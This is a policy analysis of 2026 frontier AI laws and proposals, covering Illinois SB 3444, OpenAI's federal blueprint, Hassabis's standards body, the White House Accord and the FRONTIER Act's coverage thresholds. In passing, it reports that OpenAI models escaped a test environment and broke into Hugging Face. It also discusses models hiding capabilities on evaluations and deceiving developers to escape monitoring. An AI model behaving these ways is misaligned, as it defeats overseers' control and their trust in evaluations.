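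SB 3444 defined a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model's own criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it met three conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol and followed it up to the model's release.
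- It had published a transparency report when it released the model.

These were conditions for protection, not duties. A developer that ignored them would owe no fine and would simply remain exposed to ordinary liability.

This protection could be very valuable to a large developer. For example, a company with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe for which a court would make it pay $5 billion would have an expected cost of $500,000 a year, and one judgment could bankrupt it. If the company already publishes a safety framework and system cards, as OpenAI does, it could remove most of that exposure at almost no cost. A start-up whose model fell below both figures could not get the protection even if it published the same documents, so a coverage threshold that spares small companies from duties would in this case have denied them a benefit.

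The harm threshold also meant that the bill protected developers most in the worst disasters, where their incentive to be careful matters most. A careless developer could be liable under ordinary law if its model caused $900 million in damage, but would be protected if the damage reached $1.1 billion.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The developer chose the content of its protocol within broad headings, and did not have to show that it had kept its promises to monitor the model after release. It could skip the documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a suitable protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's code of practice, or made an agreement with a federal agency to test its models. Lehane had proposed both options to Newsom in August 2025, which is good evidence that OpenAI's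 ideas reached the bill, though not that OpenAI drafted it.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI said it supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Law professor Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, so a rule that protects everyone except those who act intentionally or recklessly sets a very low bar. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give companies near-total protection in exchange for very little.

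There is a reasonable argument for some protection of this kind. A legislature can use it to reward precautions that it could not easily require, and a company that knows what it must do to avoid ruin may invest more in doing it. But the argument holds only if the conditions for protection make a catastrophe less likely, and the conditions in SB 3444 mainly required documents that the largest developers already produced.

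SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. A week later, SB 315 had passed both chambers.

### Anthropic's campaign in the states

In Illinois, Anthropic first supported SB 3261, which combined a catastrophic-risk plan and incident reports with rules on children's safety. Munis reports that the bill would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic had dropped liability from its 2025 transparency proposal, so it was now supporting more than it had asked for a year earlier, although this liability covered harm to individual children, not catastrophes.

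By June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing more generally that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". He wrote that they had seemed like all that was possible when few policymakers would consider anything stronger. Terms.Law describes a theory in which each state imposes stricter duties than the last, raising the standard for the whole field. OpenAI wants later states to match the earlier ones. The two approaches produced the same result on SB 315 because OpenAI was willing to add audits to the common standard.

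In Massachusetts, Anthropic and safety groups supported AI safety language in a large economic development bill, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. After the state Senate passed its version, Fernandez wrote that it "raises the bar on AI safety" while still allowing innovation.

Critics of Anthropic suspect regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to hold back its competitors. Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training cost (Fortune, 2026). This is a fair description of SB 315, which requires audits only of companies with revenue above $500 million. But such exemptions don't rule out regulatory capture, because a company can also gain from rules that require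 what it already does and its large rivals do not. Still, SB 3444 fits the critics' complaint much better than anything Anthropic supported in Illinois.

### What New York and Illinois copied

Both states copied California on coverage. New York took its June 2025 threshold from the vetoed SB 1047 and its final one from SB 53. Illinois legislators passed the version with California's two figures, although they had other models. An earlier House bill, HB 3506, used a computing cost of $100 million, according to its Illinois General Assembly text, and SB 3444 had its "or" test.

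New York and Illinois also copied California's mistakes. Both kept the definition that leaves out cyberattacks directed by people, and neither added a research-spending test to cover rich laboratories with no sales. It seems unlikely that legislators in both states examined these gaps and independently decided to keep them.

The companies' influence on coverage was therefore mostly indirect. California's revenue test started with a figure from Anthropic's blog post, and New York and Illinois adopted it at $500 million. OpenAI then gave New York a reason to copy California exactly. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, had a different coverage threshold and failed.

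The states were more independent in setting duties. New York kept its June bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois adopted the same deadline, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to allow 15 days, as SB 53 later did. The audit requirement could also have come from more than one source. SB 1047 had required annual audits, and so did HB 4705, an Illinois House bill that resembled the one Anthropic supported, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

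## Federal proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta

The state laws modelled on California's all use two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, to determine who must comply. The companies' federal proposals go further than these laws on duties but include almost no numerical thresholds, so it is hard to tell who would have to comply.

OpenAI and Microsoft first asked the federal government in May 2023 to license frontier AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. He thought a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, although officials would have to change it as algorithms improved. He preferred a capability threshold, and suggested covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Nine days later,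 in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. It called compute a workable but imperfect proxy, and thought a definition based on dangerous abilities would last longer but be harder to write.

Neither company proposed a numerical threshold. The threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's October 2023 executive order triggered only reporting duties. Congress never created a licence, and by August 2025 OpenAI was asking California to accept companies' European and federal commitments in place of state requirements.

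### OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI published a much fuller federal plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026. Under the three-part plan, Congress would pass a national law built on the state laws. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. Federal agencies would invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

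OpenAI's method for the first part is "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws first and Congress then turns their common core into a federal law that replaces them. OpenAI names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the models. In 2024 it had told Wiener that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. In 2026 it still wanted a single national law, but it now treated the state laws as a basis for it.

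OpenAI's proposed federal law would require companies to assess severe risks, put safeguards in place, publish safety frameworks and release reports, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Most of these requirements already exist in at least one state, but OpenAI's list of risks is broader than the states'. It includes cyber risks, without SB 53's exclusion of attacks directed by people, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

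OpenAI also wrote that liability rules should not contain "blanket safe harbors", although it had supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would have given developers something very close to one.

### Who would owe what

OpenAI uses different words for the companies that would owe each duty.

| Duty | Who would owe it, in OpenAI's words |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments, safety frameworks, incident reports, security for unreleased weights | "Companies" |
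| Annual audit by an independent third party | "Large frontier developers" |
| Evaluation by CAISI before public release | Developers of "the most capable frontier models" |
| Periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies | "Frontier developers above specified capability thresholds" |

OpenAI does not define any of these groups with a figure, a benchmark or a list of abilities. "Large frontier developers" is the easiest to define, because state laws already define the term. If Congress copied those laws, it would presumably copy their two figures too. But no state requires a government evaluation before release, so Congress would have no state definition of the most capable models to copy.

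The groups would overlap only partly. Under the states' definition, a laboratory with $80 million in revenue that trained the world's best biology model would be exempt from the annual audit, but it would probably have to submit the model to CAISI. A large technology company with an unremarkable model trained using more than 10^26 operations would face the audit but probably wouldn't have to submit the model.

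OpenAI described its recommendations as guiding principles and left the details to policymakers, industry and technical experts. It could have proposed a capability threshold from its own Preparedness Framework, such as requiring a CAISI evaluation of any model that reached its High level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. Leaving the details open is reasonable for the design of a new agency but less so for the coverage threshold, because without one a company cannot tell whether the law would apply to it or estimate what it would cost.

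### Preemption

OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States would still regulate matters such as child safety and the environment. Preemption would depend on the risk a state law addresses, not on which developers it covers. This could leave a gap. A company with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations and $300 million in revenue now has basic duties in California. If Congress regulated only large frontier developers but preempted every state law on the same risks, that company would have no such duties under state or federal law. Congress could avoid the gap by preempting state laws only for the developers that the federal law covers.

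In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as OpenAI's paper, Khan (2026) expects years of litigation over the phrase unless Congress defines it precisely. Khan also worries that Congress could preempt state laws as soon as it passes a statute, while CAISI would need years to develop its evaluation methods and certify assessors. In the meantime, states could not enforce their laws and the federal government would have little to put in their place. This seems to be the blueprint's most serious practical problem, but also one of the easiest to fix, since Congress could delay preemption until CAISI was ready.

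In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi liked the plan more than expected and called it a serious starting point, but would accept preemption of state laws only under strict conditions. Thezvi thinks Congress could reasonably override state rules on audits or safety frameworks once it has its own. But if Congress overrode everything states might do about frontier risk and then never legislated again, thezvi argues, the country would have given up a great deal for some modest transparency. Thezvi also argues that million-dollar fines like those in the state laws are far too small to make the largest developers comply.

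### An evaluation that cannot stop a release

Under the blueprint, CAISI would examine a model's abilities, how well its safeguards work and how risky the resulting product is. It would then recommend changes, but OpenAI says it should not approve or block releases. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

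Khan concludes that such an evaluation is closer to advice than to a condition of release. Publicity and later liability may be enough to discipline a company in most cases, but liability cannot undo an attack with a biological weapon. The deadline also makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. If six laboratories submitted models in the same month and CAISI had staff to examine only four, the other two could legally release theirs without an evaluation. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, which would be a clear improvement and would still protect developers from indefinite delay.

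A serious argument for OpenAI's design is that a government office that can forbid a release has power over what people may publish and use, and it may be slow or political. OpenAI wanted CAISI to do the work partly because it is a civilian body. The White House had just given the National Security Agency the job of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Dean Ball, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on regulating companies instead of models, called OpenAI's approach reasonable. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he warned that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice.

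The federal government can also stop a release without a statute giving CAISI that power. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI then agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-vetted partners at launch. As thezvi had predicted, officials who see an alarming result will probably act whether or not a law authorises them to. Without a CAISI veto, releases could therefore still be blocked by officials with broader powers and no published capability threshold to apply.

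### The objection about start-ups

OpenAI says its framework should avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups" and should not lock the current industry structure into law. Khan replies that OpenAI asserts this protection without specifying how to provide it. She compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Whether the start-up can afford them depends on where the threshold is and who pays for compliance, and OpenAI specifies neither.

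If an annual audit and the staff to support it cost $3 million, that would be 0.6 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 15 percent for one earning $20 million. The smaller company would have to pay as soon as it trained a large enough model if Congress set the threshold by compute alone, but would pay nothing if Congress adopted the states' revenue test.

Reverse federalism therefore suggests an answer to Khan's objection as it applies to audits, though OpenAI doesn't state that answer. The objection still holds for the CAISI evaluation and the technical assessments, which OpenAI ties to capability rather than size. A start-up with one of the most dangerous models should probably face an evaluation, since its lack of money doesn't make the model safer, but someone has to pay for it. Khan points out that with about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments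 itself instead of building an industry of private assessors. That would reduce conflicts of interest, and if taxpayers funded the work, it would also spare small developers most of the cost.

Khan's broader criticism is about who would write the definitions. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement with frontier developers, using data they supply. Whoever sets those measures would largely decide which companies are above a capability threshold. CAISI would have to rely on the companies' expertise, but it could publish its methods and have outsiders check them.

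### What OpenAI asked for later

In July, Lehane restated the case for reverse federalism and called a House discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward". He argued that a stronger CAISI could help prevent harm, instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. An office without the power to stop a release would be poorly equipped to do that. Lehane said duties should apply to companies "developing the most capable systems", but did not describe those companies more specifically.

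On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request came after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for incidents such as break-ins during training and evaluation, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

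Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also give OpenAI a regulatory "moat", because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. How much the rules would protect OpenAI depends on which of SB 53's two tiers they applied to. If only developers with revenue above $500 million had to monitor their training runs, start-ups would be unaffected and OpenAI's main rivals would face the same costs as OpenAI. A start-up could face a heavy new expense if the duty applied to every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

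The August request also shows a limit of capability thresholds. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so before release, during an evaluation. If a law covers a model only after evaluations show what it can do, it would be hard to use that law to require monitoring during those same evaluations. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer can check it before training starts.

OpenAI nevertheless moved further towards capability-based rules in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. He wrote that duties should fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems", and not on start-ups, small developers or researchers who are "nowhere near the frontier". He again gave no number, benchmark or list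 of abilities.

His phrase combines a size test with a capability test. A rich company with weak models would fall outside it, and so would a university. It is unclear whether the phrase covers a start-up that has little money but is close to the frontier, and supporters of the two tests disagree about that case. The start-up would be covered if capability alone decided, but if the law also required a company to be well resourced, the start-up would be exempt however dangerous its model was. Lehane wrote that obligations should be "proportionate to capabilities and risks", which might mean that capability should determine how much a covered company must do, not whether the law covers it.

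Lehane also changed his position on what states should do. In July he had warned them about "policy creep". In September he wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. The other two cover children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

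### Hassabis's benchmark test

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the most specific of these proposals on coverage. It calls for a national standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI body would choose benchmarks and set a minimum score for each. A model that met these thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and any organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab".

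At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each new model with the standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could therefore stop a release, a power that OpenAI would deny to CAISI. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the risks became serious enough.

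The proposal contains no compute threshold and no test of company size. Hassabis writes that non-frontier models, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt, but a start-up with ten employees and no revenue would still be a Frontier Lab if its model scored highly enough. The rules could also apply to foreign models and open models. This addresses the California expert group's worry about companies such as DeepSeek much better than a revenue test does. The rules would be hard to enforce against a developer that posts its weights online from abroad, although the government could still forbid American companies to offer the model as a service.

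Hassabis doesn't name the benchmarks or the scores, and which models need testing would depend on how the standards body updates them. Suppose it sets the threshold at 80 points on some test in January and raises it to 90 in July because the best models have improved. The same model, scoring 85, would need testing if its developer released it in the spring but not in August. Raising the threshold would make sense if the aim were to examine whatever is new, but it would be dangerous if a model scoring 85 could help somebody build a weapon.

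Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months today's dangerous cyber capabilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones, could exist in open models beyond any government's control. Those models might by then be well behind the frontier, so if the thresholds rose with the best models, the body would no longer have to test them. The body could fix this by keeping some thresholds at the level where harm becomes possible, even once ordinary models reached it. But the number of covered developers would then grow every year, and the rules would reach many of the small companies that Hassabis wants to exempt.

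If benchmark scores trigger duties, developers might also be tempted to make their models score badly. Hassabis expects the opposite, because the "Frontier" label would carry prestige. He is probably right about general benchmarks, since companies already advertise high scores to customers. A high score for designing pathogens doesn't attract customers, so tests of dangerous abilities need more protection against this. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret from the laboratories. That would stop developers from training a model to pass them, but a capable model might still hide what it can do.

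Frequent updates raise a legal difficulty. Hassabis suggests revising the evaluations every quarter at first. Khan, writing about OpenAI's blueprint, points out that administrative law requires federal agencies to consult the public and give reasons when they rewrite binding rules. This usually takes longer than three months. A private body might move faster, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member firm before FINRA's federal supervisor had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body could expect similar lawsuits if it decided on its own which companies a law covered.

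Hassabis published the proposal under his own name, and Axios described it as a personal manifesto, so it may not reflect Google's policy in every respect. In its March 2025 comments to the White House on the planned federal AI strategy, Google had asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Hassabis does not mention state laws, so he leaves open whether a company that passed the body's tests would still have to comply with SB 53.

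Hassabis told Axios that he had briefed the Trump administration and the heads of other laboratories before publishing, and that the other leaders broadly agreed. He wanted the body to be running by the end of 2026. In the same report, Axios contrasted his plan with that of Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. Both chief executives wanted the federal government to regulate their companies, and they differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

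### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Hassabis's proposal "important", and Altman also welcomed it, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. This is weak evidence of what threshold either company would accept, because Hassabis had left the benchmarks and scores blank, so endorsing the plan committed them to little. Nadella's support was at least consistent with Microsoft's 2023 blueprint, in which the company preferred a definition based on abilities to one based on compute.

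Meta's main argument about coverage in 2024 concerned open models, which Hassabis's proposal would also cover. At the White House in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that technology companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and he stressed the need for public confidence in AI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He did not say which companies a law should cover or suggest a threshold.

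In March 2023, a few months before he announced xAI, Elon Musk supported a rough capability threshold by signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It did not explain how to measure "more powerful", and a pause is not a coverage rule for a permanent law. Musk was speaking for himself and gave no figure, as was also the case when he supported SB 1047 the following year.

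### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg was speaking at the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new official term for all AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

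- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

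The Accord creates no legal requirements. It refers to possible future laws or regulations but does not commit anyone to them. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will keep a self-regulatory system for major developers. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, credited the president's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Three weeks earlier, Lehane had asked for both voluntary industry standards and mandatory federal rules, but OpenAI had now obtained only the voluntary part.

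A voluntary agreement needs no coverage threshold because it applies to the companies that sign it. Nobody has to count training operations, add up affiliates' revenue or decide which abilities are dangerous. The Accord covers Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips, because Nvidia signed it. Under a statute, someone would have to establish whether Nvidia's own models were large or capable enough to count.

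The Accord's simplicity leaves gaps that a statute would not. Microsoft did not sign, although it had proposed licences for frontier developers three years earlier. A start-up or foreign laboratory that reaches the frontier in 2027 will have no commitments under the Accord unless it joins, and a signatory can leave without paying a penalty. The Accord would be a poor substitute for state law under the kind of equivalence route OpenAI once proposed to California.

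The administration has since added deadlines. Officials from its AI task force met the companies in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That article lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September reports had listed xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. They would thus have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. The Accord's auditors would also have a harder task, because they must judge whether a company's controls work, while those in Illinois need only judge whether it has complied with the law. But Illinois can penalise a large developer that refuses an audit, and the White House has no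 such power under the Accord.

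## Size tiers in the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

While the companies were asking Congress for a national law without saying exactly whom it should cover, two House members wrote their own thresholds. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, two days after OpenAI's blueprint. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later they introduced a revised version of its frontier-model provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Both texts start with training compute and then sort developers by money, though they measure the money very differently. Neither uses a capability threshold to decide whom it covers.

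### The June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defined a frontier developer as one that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had gross revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A large frontier developer needed revenue above $500 million. The $500 million threshold matches California's, but the $50 million one was new. As Future of Privacy Forum points out, the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers.

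Every frontier developer would have had to publish a report when it released a model, and to report serious incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Lori Trahan's office lists two main additional duties for large developers: writing and following a safety framework, and hiring an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by CAISI, to check their compliance and the quality of the framework.

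The $50 million minimum would have removed some companies' existing duties. A laboratory with revenue of $30 million and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has basic duties in California. The draft would have given that laboratory no federal duties. It would also have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, leaving the laboratory with no duties under either set of rules.

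### Three tiers based mainly on spending

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) removed the revenue condition from the bottom tier and added development spending as a criterion for the upper tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Duty tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; incident reports |
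| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

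The amounts include affiliates. The middle tier starts at about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, averaged over three years. Almost any company that can spend that much on AI will have at least $17 million in revenue, so spending usually determines whether a company reaches this tier. The top tier starts at about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending a year.

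A developer has to meet both the spending and revenue conditions, which leaves a gap that California also left. A laboratory that spent $9 billion on AI but sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where neither a safety framework nor an audit is required. Deleting the revenue condition would close the gap without covering companies that spend little on AI. The sponsors have not explained why they kept the condition.

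The spending test does spare companies that make their money outside AI. If a bank with $10 billion in revenue spent $150 million on AI and trained one model above the compute threshold, it would be a large frontier developer under California law but an ordinary frontier developer under the bill.

The bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. Many companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so they would have to decide how much of the cost was "attributable" to development. A company with spending near the $1 billion threshold would have some room to argue about whether it meets it.

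The 36-month totals are recalculated monthly, so the test can cover a company sooner than California's SB 53 does. Once the act had been in force for a year, a start-up that passed both figures in March would become a large frontier developer on April 1 and have 90 days to publish a framework. Under SB 53, a company whose revenue passes $500 million in March becomes one the following January.

The text also has some errors that a committee would need to correct. It prints the compute figure as 10 × 26, or 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan's office gives 10^26, obviously the intended number. The definition of affiliates has a less obvious error. It covers only companies that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a parent that owns an AI laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue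 and spending might not count.

### What each tier would owe

The bottom tier's transparency report is much like California's basic report. The bill also lists risk assessments among the report's contents, but only those done under the developer's safety framework. A bottom-tier developer isn't required to have a framework, so it may have no assessments to report.

Incident reporting would be stricter than in California. Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. If people were in imminent danger, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

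The attorney general could seek penalties from developers in all three tiers, whereas SB 53 fines only large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. A violation lasting 50 days could therefore cost a developer $50 million, about the minimum revenue over three years that puts a company in the middle tier. State attorneys general who opt in to receiving the developers' reports could also sue.

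Large frontier developers would face an annual audit similar to the one in Illinois, in which an outside auditor would check whether the company had substantially followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass such an audit. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

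In the top tier, a licensed verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and precautions were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to answer the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the answer was adequate. The bill would penalise a developer for failing to answer but not for rejecting a recommendation, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory.

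The standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This principle is sensible but very hard to apply. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung judged in 2024 that nobody could yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely on numerical limits, and a verifier would also have to estimate the benefits. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

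The duty might also start late. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier from when the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. Applicants for a license would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, where many people qualified for the work have been employed. If nobody qualified, the top tier would have no extra duties.

Whatever a frontier developer's size tier, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. OpenAI's blueprint would have denied CAISI any such power. The bill would also forbid federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk in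 any other way, so they could not cite one to justify another freeze like June's export-control order against Anthropic.

The order still depends on the compute threshold. The Secretary could not use this power against the developer of a small biology model trained with 10^24 operations, even if that model were the most dangerous one in the country.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after public notice and comment. The office would have to review them at least every two years and publish its decision on whether an increase was warranted. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published. Only Congress could lower a threshold, because the bill grants no power to do so by regulation.

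There is a reasonable case for this. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on a small group, and small developers could be sure that no official would extend the law to them.

However, the limit fits poorly with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must choose the thresholds that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking advances in algorithms into account. Better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But an Under Secretary who concluded that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous could not lower the threshold to cover them. The bill would serve its purpose better if it let the Under Secretary move the thresholds in both directions, with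 the same notice and delay.

The June draft seems to have been more flexible. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says the Secretary of Commerce could update key definitions by rule, and does not limit these updates to increases. The Future of Privacy Forum says CAISI's director would have recommended changes every year from 2028.

In 2024 Anthropic asked California for the same one-way rule, without success. It did not repeat the request in its 2025 proposal, so the matching rule in the FRONTIER Act is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill.

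### State law below the threshold

The bill's preemption clause makes the missing power more important. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Unlike the draft's version, it has no expiry date. It protects every AI developer, including those with no federal duties.

The clause would bar Illinois from requiring incident reports from companies that train biology models with 10^24 operations, even though no federal rule would require those reports. This gap would grow whenever the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold, because developers released from federal duties would still be exempt from state ones. Congress could close the gap by preempting state law only for developers that the federal act covers.

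The word "new" is also unclear. It might exempt laws that states had already passed, but the summary from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. State whistleblower rules would probably remain in force, since they are not among the three areas. The bill omits the draft's federal whistleblower protections.

### Anthropic's billion dollars and the bill's

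Anthropic's July 2025 proposal and the FRONTIER Act both include a figure of $1 billion in spending, but they use it differently. Anthropic gave about $1 billion a year as an example, counted research or capital spending of any kind, and offered spending as an alternative to $100 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act spreads the $1 billion over three years, which makes its annual threshold about a third as high. It counts only spending on AI development and requires both spending and revenue.

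The bill counts only spending on AI, which makes it closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 rule, although that rule had no revenue condition.

No public document shows that either text influenced the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, justified the spending test by saying that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" would leave smaller innovators free to build new technology. In the same release, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the draft but did not mention developers.

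With SB 53, by contrast, a committee cited Anthropic's blog post for the $100 million figure. The sponsors could well have known about Anthropic's idea of a spending test, since Anthropic published it a year before the bill and proposed another version in June 2026. But a round number and a similar idea are not enough to show that they took it from Anthropic.

### What changed between June and July

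| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed for basic duties | Over $50 million in the previous year | None |
| Test for owing a safety framework | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Every large frontier developer | Only very large ones |
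| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Helping people make a cyber weapon | Not in the definition of catastrophic risk | Included |
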